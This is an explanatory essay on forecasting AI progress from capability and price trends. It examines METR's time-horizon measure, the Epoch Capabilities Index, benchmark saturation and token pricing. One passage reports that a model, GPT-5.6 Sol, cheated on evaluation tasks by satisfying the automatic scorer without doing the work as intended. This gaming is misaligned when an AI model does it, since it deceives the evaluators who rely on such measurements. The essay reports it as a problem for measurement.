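# Forecasting from capability and price trends, and stating in advance what would break the forecast

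## The two trends and the claim that they will continue

Trend extrapolation is a way to forecast a technology by measuring how fast some quantity has been changing and assuming that it will keep changing at that rate. When applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the method usually relies on two quantities, capability and price. Capability is what the systems can do, and on some measures it has doubled every few months. Price is the least it costs to buy a given standard of performance, and it is several times lower than it was a year earlier. Forecasters combine the two trends to claim that a machine will do a stated task for a stated sum by a stated date.

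OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) cites both trends. It says that in a few years AI went from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, while the cost of a given level of intelligence fell about fortyfold a year. It then forecasts that AI will make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Other estimates of the price fall are lower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated about tenfold a year in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025), and *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run standard AI tests, found between fivefold and tenfold.

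Much of the argument about capability relies on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for the research organisation RAND, reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in the rest of its title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

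### Why the scale is logarithmic

Forecasters plot both trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from one hour to two takes up as much space as the step from 100 hours to 200. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. On an ordinary scale, the early part of such a series would look flat and the later part would rise steeply, so it would be hard to tell by eye whether growth had sped up or continued at the same rate.

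Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of cost records for 53 technologies, write the rule for prices as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt),

where p(t) is the price at time t and μ is the rate of change. Taking logarithms turns this into log p(t) = log p(0) + μt, a straight line with slope μ, which is negative when the price falls. Why expect that shape at all? Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group, gives the usual reason: exponential growth arises when growth is proportional to current size, as it often is with investment. But plenty of technologies show no such line. Farmer and Lafond point out that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has wandered within a factor of about three for 150 years without any long-term trend, and that nuclear electricity has generally become dearer, while solar modules have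 fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year. A doubling time of 131 days therefore means growth of about 7 times a year, and one of seven months about 3.3 times. Conversely, a quantity that changes by a factor of F each year doubles or halves every 365/log₂F days. A price that falls tenfold a year halves about every 110 days. It halves every 157 days at a fivefold rate and every 69 days at OpenAI's 40-fold rate. These differences compound, so a thousandfold fall in price would take 1.9 years at the 40-fold rate, three years at tenfold, and 4.3 years at fivefold.

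A logarithmic scale also separates errors in level from errors in slope. If every measured horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line sits too high but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days per doubling moves the date of a milestone by about five months, however far off the milestone is. An error in the slope is worse because it shifts distant milestones more than near ones. The reanalysis could not rule out such an error, since the doubling time could change if the people who set the human times were more skilled on the harder tasks.

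### One surface, two slopes

The capability trend and the price trend are closer to two views of one surface than to two separate facts. On any date, each level of capability has a lowest price at which someone can buy it. Plotting those prices against capability gives a curve, and stacking the curves for successive dates forms the surface.

A hypothetical example makes the link exact. Suppose we measure capability by the length of task a system can complete, and a ten-hour task costs $100 at the start. Suppose also that capability at a fixed price doubles three times a year, and that on any one date a task twice as long costs 2.15 times as much.

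| Date | 10-hour task | 20-hour task | 40-hour task | 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $215 | $462 | $994 |
| After 4 months | $47 | $100 | $215 | $462 |
| After 8 months | $22 | $47 | $100 | $215 |
| After 12 months | $10 | $22 | $47 | $100 |

The diagonal of $100 entries shows the capability trend, in which capability at a fixed price doubles three times in a year. Each column shows a price trend, in which the price of a fixed capability falls about tenfold in the same year, because 2.15 cubed is 9.9. In general, if capability at a fixed price doubles g times a year, and each doubling multiplies the price by m on any given date, the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of m^g a year. Someone who cites both trends to support a forecast is therefore largely citing the same improvement twice.

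*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same geometry for the cost of training a model rather than using one. Better chips and better algorithms shift the curve that relates spending to performance. The horizontal shift is the "access effect", which is the fall in the cost of reaching a given performance, and the vertical shift is the "performance effect", which is the gain in performance for a given budget. As an example of the access effect, the paper reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year.

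The formula is easy to misuse because it requires the trend in capability at a fixed price, while headline charts usually show the frontier, which is the best performance available on a date at any price. *The Price of Progress* warns that much of the recent advance on difficult tests came only with more expensive models. If the most anyone will pay per task in the constructed example also rises 4.6-fold a year, the extra spending buys two further doublings, so the frontier doubles five times a year while capability at a fixed price still doubles three times. A forecaster who put the frontier's five doublings into the formula would calculate that prices fall 46-fold a year, when they actually fall tenfold.

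The relation also no longer holds if either rate changes. If each doubling cost only 1.5 times as much, the same three doublings a year would go with a 3.4-fold price fall. There is some evidence that the rates change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after more than two months of access to the AI developer Anthropic, found the company's models improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. If capability at a fixed price grew 1.9 times as fast in the constructed example, the yearly price fall would go from tenfold to nearly eightyfold. However, METR's overall estimate ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful from the published report, so outsiders must take much of the finding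 on trust.

A test's maximum score also weakens the link between the capability and price trends. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, accuracy on that test could barely improve, whatever happened to the price.

### Extrapolation, forecast, scenario forecast

People use "forecast" for three different kinds of statement, and evidence bears on each of them differently.

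An extrapolation gives the value a quantity will reach if its trend continues, but not whether the trend will continue. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 METR estimate that put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at nearly five hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take three more doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that takes 21 months, until autumn 2027; if it doubles every 131 days, it takes 13 months, until early 2027. Sarma and colleagues give the late 2020s for the longer-run trend and late 2026 or early 2027 for the faster one. Their first date is a little later than this arithmetic suggests, as one would expect if Opus 4.5 was above the trend line, which they say it was. All of these dates can be correct as extrapolations because each rests on different assumptions.

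Unlike an extrapolation, a forecast is not conditional on the trend continuing, and it comes with a probability. For example, Farmer and Lafond used the record of many other technologies to estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Turning an extrapolation into a forecast requires a reason to think the trend will continue at the same rate. Epoch AI's rule is to look into the causes of recent growth and then assume that it continues "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this". On that basis it argues that the largest models of 2030 will probably use 1,000 times the computing power of the largest models of 2025. The rule is a sensible starting point, though careful people could disagree about which reasons are obvious.

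A scenario forecast also predicts the consequences of a trend. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which runs from the capabilities of that year through rapid gains to AI systems that automate AI research. Each step from the measured trend to an event in the world needs a linking assumption, for instance that success on test tasks carries over to paid work. If that assumption is false, the forecast can be wrong even when the slope is right. Naam disputes this kind of assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter pieces of real research work than the charts imply, and that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extended METR line would predict. If he is right,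 this undermines the linking assumption first, and METR's line could still continue because it describes benchmark performance.

Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when its effects show up in the economy. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

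### Wright's curve and Moore's line

The method grew out of two earlier ones, which put different things on the horizontal axis. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published curves that plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences* that the curves looked straight when both axes were logarithmic. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give the law in its modern form: the cost of a given model in a given plant falls as a power function of the cumulative number built, so every doubling of that number lowers the cost by the same percentage. For Boeing's B-17 bomber, Mishina's simplest fit gives 27.9% fewer direct labour hours per doubling. The hours per airframe fell from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina warns that this estimate is biased because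 the errors of the fit are correlated from one month to the next. He adds that in most studies of such curves, total output and the rate of output tend to rise together, so researchers can rarely tell from the data alone whether practice or scale caused the improvement.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on a chip against time, using just five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) projected that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year, from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975. He also forecast that a component in 1970 would cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965, which means halving about every 18 months. Moore linked the two trends because packing more components onto a chip spread its cost, up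 to the point where, as he recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*, yields collapsed and costs shot up. He wrote in the 1965 article that, with better processing, the number of components at which each one was cheapest "is rising rapidly while the entire cost curve is falling".

When output grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same straight line against time, so we can't tell them apart from past data. Their predictions differ when effort changes. If production stalls, Wright's law predicts that improvement will stall too, while Moore's law predicts that it will continue. Most charts of AI progress, like Moore's law, plot improvement against time. Epoch AI's argument is closer to Wright's law, since it ties capability to computing power, and computing power to investment that has to keep growing.

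### What the method has to answer

Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic who asks how anyone knows that a historical trend will continue. For a claim about AI with a specific date, that challenge consists of three questions.

The price estimates above differ by more than two years on when a thousandfold fall would be complete, and this margin of error does not account for a possible change of slope.

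OpenAI conceded that it "could of course be wrong" about 2028, but named no observation that would show it was. Sarma and colleagues come closer by proposing a threshold, though they give no date for it. They propose that planners should revise the assumptions behind the slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

By 1975, Moore's projection had come true. He then added newer data and slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years. The newer data included a larger share of microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips. Part of the revision may therefore reflect a change in progress and part a change in what he was counting. It is far easier to agree on how to tell the two apart before the new data arrive.

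## Measuring capability so that it can be extrapolated

Forecasters have to construct a capability measure, a number that stands for what a system can do, before they can extrapolate a trend. Moore could count the components on a chip, and anyone else who counted them would have reached the same number, but capability has no such unit. The vertical axis of the best-known chart of AI progress shows a statistical estimate, which other statisticians can criticise and improve, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

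The unit of that number must mean the same thing for a system from 2020 as for one from 2026. The scale must also extend well above the best system of the day, so that there is room to extrapolate the trend. Equal steps on the scale should represent equal amounts of progress, because extending a straight line assumes that next year's progress will match this year's.

### Why a percentage score runs out of room

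Most AI tests report the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on one of them, MMLU, which covers subjects from history to genetics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those two scores rises about 14 points a year and passes 100% in 2024, but scores reached only 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest realistic score is near 93%.

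A test is saturated when it has too few hard items left to tell strong systems apart. Tests can't tell very weak systems apart either. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a bad system and a terrible one both score 0%, so a test can compare systems only during the short time when their scores are in the middle of the scale.

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one leaves room for scores to rise again, but the new scores are in a different unit. Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, had a best score of 13.4% when it came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026, but nobody knows how to convert those points into MMLU points. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example, in which a chart of speech recognition scores might have let someone in 2013 predict speech recognition in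 2015, but not the rapid improvement in reading comprehension after 2016.

It is harder still to find a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no AI measure works like temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding would matter far more than later gains in the success rate. Test scores may therefore rank systems correctly without showing how much better one is than another.

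That objection is strong against claims that AI is "accelerating" or "hitting a wall", because those claims compare the sizes of steps. It is weaker against a forecast that a measure will pass a particular value, which depends only on the measure continuing to move regularly.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR addressed the problem of units by measuring each task in the time it takes a skilled person. This puts a few-second question about programming syntax on the same scale as an eight-hour job speeding up trading software.

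The calculation starts with a suite of tasks. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. Software engineers make timed attempts at them, typically about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages ratios, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

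Each AI system then receives the same instructions and works alone. METR runs it several times on a task, since a system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The scorer records each run as a success or a failure. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It does not mean that the system can work for two hours, because the calculation does not include how long the AI takes.

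The next step fits a curve to these results, separately for each system:

logit(p) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, in minutes, p is the probability that the system succeeds, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The parameter a is the logit for one-minute tasks, where log₂(t) is zero, and b is the amount the logit falls each time the task length doubles. At a success rate of 50%, the odds are even and the logit is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). For any other success rate q, the horizon is 2^((a − logit(q))/b).

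In a constructed example with t in minutes, a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes | 8% |

The 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. For 80% success the logit is 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 26 minutes.

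The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate test of reliability. METR (2026) acknowledges that better performance on very long tasks can have the odd effect of lowering a system's 80% horizon. Suppose that new successes on long tasks flatten the constructed curve to a = 3.2 and b = 0.4. The 50% horizon doubles to 256 minutes, while the 80% horizon falls from 26 minutes to 23, even though the system may be no less reliable than before.

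Nguyen and Fithian also tested a variant, first tried in research for METR, in which every system has the same b. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 scoring metrics. Under that variant, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth if b is 0.6. The trends in the two horizons must then have the same doubling time, so a forecaster can't cite one to confirm the other.

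Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR uses release dates only in this step, so the earlier curve-fitting does not build in exponential growth. When the points fall near a line, that is a finding about the systems and the tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to keep a constant scale is to join many tests. Ho and colleagues did this with the statistical framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score for AI systems. The framework belongs to item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time.

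As a simplified, hypothetical example of the joining, suppose the logit of a system's score equals its ability minus the test's difficulty. System X scores 50% on an easy test. System Y scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one. System Z scores 88% on the hard test. Since the logit of 88% is about 2, Y is two units higher in ability than X, and Z is two units higher than Y. Z is therefore four units above X, although the two never took the same test. The formula predicts that Z would score about 98% on the easy test, so two equal steps in ability would raise the score on that test by 38 points and then by 10.

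The index can absorb new tests as old ones saturate, provided that some systems take both, and it covers a wider range of work than METR's suite. But its scale has no natural zero or unit, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score of 150 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other systems' scores, and it is meaningless to say that one system scored twice as high as another. Nguyen and Fithian see a trade-off in which Epoch AI gains breadth and METR gains a unit that people can interpret. Breadth is also limited because, as Epoch AI notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, few benchmarks span a wide enough range of releases. That study found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

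Ho and colleagues connected the two approaches in December 2025 by mapping their scale onto time horizons. Naam's rule of thumb for the same conversion is that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points gained on the Epoch index. A gain of 15 points would then mean three doublings, or tasks eight times as long.

The conversion is useful for systems that METR has not tested, but it is easy to extrapolate too far with it. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. When METR supplied the data for the conversion, its suite contained hardly any tasks that long. The estimate therefore assumes that the same relation between index points and hours holds beyond the range where anyone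 checked it.

### Do equal steps in human time mean equal progress?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve, shared by all the systems. Their fuller model also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, lets related tasks resemble one another, and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs by one system on one task to succeed or fail together. They compared the models by fitting each one on four fifths of the data and scoring its predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used as the test.

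The time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how difficult it is for an AI, but difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range the relation is close to the straight line that METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

In METR's January estimates, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about two years later, had one of 60 minutes. That is about four doublings, three of them in the flat stretch, so the data do not support a forecast that the next four will take as long. Estimates for systems of that period are also especially unstable, because in the flat stretch a slight difference in ability changes the horizon a lot.

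The finding does not refute the observed doublings, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth in horizons. Because the curve is close to straight above 30 minutes, the newer models give better evidence about steady progress than the older ones, up to the length of the longest tasks.

### Errors in the human times and in the choice of tasks

The human times contain errors, but METR's method treats each one as exactly known. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the uncertainty in estimated times for tasks that no one completed. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase makes sense, because averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who worked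 on a task and never finished it, which makes the task look shorter than it is.

None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, even where the horizons themselves shifted by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled engineers worked on the harder tasks. That bias could have a larger effect, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others. Suppose that horizons appear to double six times in 24 months, but the times for the longest tasks should be twice as long. The true number of doublings would be seven, and the doubling time would fall from 4 months to 3.4.

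Changing the tasks can change the slope by more than either of those figures. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also changed its testing software, but comparisons on the same tasks showed that this explained little of the difference. It concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two doubling times have overlapping confidence intervals, but the suites also share most of their tasks, so a shift of a fifth is larger than one would like. The finding that errors in timing hardly change the doubling time doesn't extend to the choice of tasks.

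### Saturation in a measure without a maximum

A time horizon has no upper limit equivalent to a score of 100%, so when a suite of tasks becomes too easy, the estimated horizon becomes more uncertain. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success curve crosses 50%. To locate it, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Once failures become rare, the 50% horizon is longer than most of the tasks, and the estimate relies on the shape of the fitted curve where there is little data.

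Suppose two hypothetical curves both have a = 6. With b = 0.6 the horizon is about 17 hours, and with b = 0.5 it is about 68 hours. On half-hour tasks the curves predict success rates of 95% and 97%, a difference few experiments could detect. On eight-hour tasks they predict 66% and 82%. Distinguishing a 17-hour horizon from a 68-hour one therefore depends mainly on results from the longest tasks. In the January suite, only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

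The effect was already visible in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Analysis choices also begin to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, which restrains extreme parameter values during fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had changed the trend's shape as well as its level.

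The problem was much worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR gave readings of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours for the model. They differed because METR scored cheating in different ways, where cheating means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. The measured success rate is lowest when cheated runs count as failures, higher when they are left out, and highest when they count as successes. On short tasks the choice would hardly matter, because the system succeeds without cheating nearly every time. On the longest tasks, it can greatly change the reading, because the position of the crossing point depends on a few results.

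The highest reading for this model is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 20 months of progress. Depending on the reading chosen, a trend line through the 2026 data could show a slowdown or an enormous acceleration. The 11.3-hour figure is the most defensible measure of how much work the model completes as instructed. It may still understate what the model could do if it had no opportunity to cheat, because a run that ended in cheating does not show whether an honest attempt would have failed.

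Adding harder tasks is the obvious remedy, and it has worked before. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Someone with the right skills would also have to agree to take a month away from other work.

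### The update of November 2026

METR released its longer suite on 20 November 2026, in the report by Kinniment and colleagues on publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The basic method is still to rate tasks by how long people take to complete them and to have the models attempt them.

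The exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, compared with eightfold for the four-month doubling time usually quoted for the older chart. The doubling time moved so much when METR changed its tasks in January that a difference this small is no evidence that progress sped up.

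The level needs more caution. The newer model's horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, falls between the 11.3-hour and 71-hour readings for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so these figures don't establish which model has the longer horizon. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, which can have larger errors than measured times.

In the update, METR also tried to measure work that an automatic scorer can't judge. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another exercise, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results concern skills that matter for AI research, but there aren't yet enough of them over time to extrapolate a trend. The 3.6-month figure mainly covers work with a checkable answer,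 and these results are a reason not to apply it more widely. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### The slope is safer than the level

The doubling time on METR's chart has proved more reliable in testing than the horizon of any particular model. Errors in the human task times could more than double the horizons, but they changed the doubling time by less than a tenth. Replacing some of the tasks changed the doubling time by a fifth and individual horizons by more than half. The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios between the models' horizons, and many errors affect all the models alike.

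That advantage holds only when the systems took the same version of the suite under the same scoring rules, and when the newest of them still fail many of the long tasks. The latest points strongly influence a fitted line, so a saturated measurement at the end can distort its slope as well as its level. Someone fitting the line in mid-2026 would have done better to leave out GPT-5.6 Sol than to choose one of its three values.

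Predicting the date of a milestone requires both the level and the slope, however. The possible 2.3-fold error in the level would shift the date by five months, however distant the milestone is, while the gap between METR's two doubling times, 165 days and 131, adds 34 days of uncertainty for every doubling still to come. The slope error overtakes the level error after about four and a half doublings, or some 20 months. For a milestone expected within a year, the uncertainty about today's level therefore deserves the most work, even though the slope is measured better.

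The slope also describes only past progress. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the January data, fitted four reasonable models that matched the existing horizons about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

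## Measuring the price of a fixed level of capability

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from less than twofold to about 900-fold a year, even though companies publish their prices. The estimates differ partly because people use "price" to mean different things, and partly because they choose different test scores and starting dates, choices that can seem minor.

### Four prices for the same work

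The most visible figure is the list price per token. A token is a short chunk of text, usually a few letters or a word, and companies post a price per million tokens that a model reads or writes. The price of a fixed benchmark score is the lowest price at which a buyer could get that score from any company on a given date. Cost per completed task is a buyer's total spending on attempts, divided by the number of tasks finished to standard. The cost of running the frontier system is the cost of using the best system available at the time. It can rise while the others fall, because both the system and the work people give it keep changing.

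A constructed example shows how far the token price can drift from the cost of a task:

| | Start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens used per task | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the task | $1.00 | $0.80 |

The token price fell tenfold, but the task used eight times as many tokens, so its cost fell by only 20%. Reasoning models can produce this pattern because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that such models often score higher the more one spends on running them, so buyers have a reason to pay for the extra tokens.

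The table is based on every attempt succeeding. If half of the attempts succeeded at the start and 80% a year later, the cost per completed task would fall from $2 to $1. If someone also spent $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost would fall from $12 to $7.25. Making the tokens free would then save only another $1 per completed task.

### Building a fixed-capability series

To build a price series for a fixed level of capability, a researcher chooses a test and a score, finds the cheapest system that reaches the score on each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. Epoch AI did this for six tests, using list prices per token up to February 2025. One of its series follows the score that GPT-4 achieved at its release on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science:

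| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months. A line from the first point to the last falls about 27-fold a year, while the line Epoch AI fitted through all six points falls 40-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

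The estimated rate of price decline depends much more on the starting date than on the fitting method. Joining the first and last points gives a decline of about 80-fold a year when the record starts in November 2023, but only sixfold when it starts with Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024. From May 2024 the price hardly moved.

Raising the score changes the estimated rate of decline even more. GPT-4o reached 53% on the same test in May 2024, at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 matched it seven months later at $0.12. Epoch AI's fitted prices for that level fall roughly 900-fold a year. Phi 4 is the last model in both series, so the gap between 40-fold and 900-fold comes entirely from where each series starts. The 900-fold figure also covers only seven months of data, so the annual rate assumes that prices would have kept falling at the same pace for another five. The lower score is weak evidence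 of capability, because 33% is only eight points above what guessing would earn.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a given test fell by between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold across all its tests and scores. The median was 200-fold on data since January 2024. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

Later work from Epoch AI suggests that the jump from 50 to 200 may not be a real acceleration. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, found that the price of a performance level falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the price falls by an average of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and about fivefold a year. A sample restricted to recent data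 contains more levels still in their steep early phase, so its median rate of decline could rise even if every level followed the same path as before.

Because the price decline slows, extending the initial rate for a newly reached level overstates how much cheaper it will become. If the rate slows steadily between those two values, the level becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years, whereas extending the initial rate would predict 5,600 times.

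Companies also withdraw old models, and a series that tracks the lowest price to date won't reflect this. Suppose a model that reaches the chosen score for $1 is withdrawn, and the cheapest remaining model that reaches it costs $2. The series stays at $1, although buyers now have to pay $2. Using only the models on sale at each date avoids that error, but the series can then jump even if no company has raised a price.

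Forecasters can also easily count one series twice. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index as showing that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's data include the same prices for the same months, so the Stanford figure is not an independent check.

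### Counting the tokens

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI conceded in February 2026 that its earlier price series was not ideal evidence, because it did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to models training on the test questions. Researchers can account for token use by pricing a whole test run, or one question, at a given score.

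*The Price of Progress* takes this approach and finds that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, far less than Epoch AI's median of 50-fold. It also finds that running frontier models on the tests became three to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A buyer who always wanted the best score therefore faced rising bills even as any given score got cheaper.

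The price fell faster on Aider, a coding test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of its tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. That is 39 times cheaper in eight months, or about 240-fold a year if the rate had continued. But this rate comes from one score on one test over a short period, and annualising it raises the same problem as with the 53% series. The price also covers only the test run, and a company that wanted working software would still have to pay to check and maintain it.

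Emberson and Roodman's report is broader. It covers five tests of mathematics, science and puzzle games, uses data from 2023 onwards, and counts the tokens each model used. The cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell by 50% to 52% a quarter for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and by 39% to 43% for games (seven- to tenfold a year).

In the report's most striking example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models answered GPQA Diamond questions with 81% accuracy at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004, making it 725 times cheaper, a decline of more than 80-fold a year. The 13-fold average is a better basis for a forecast because it doesn't depend on one well-chosen pair of models.

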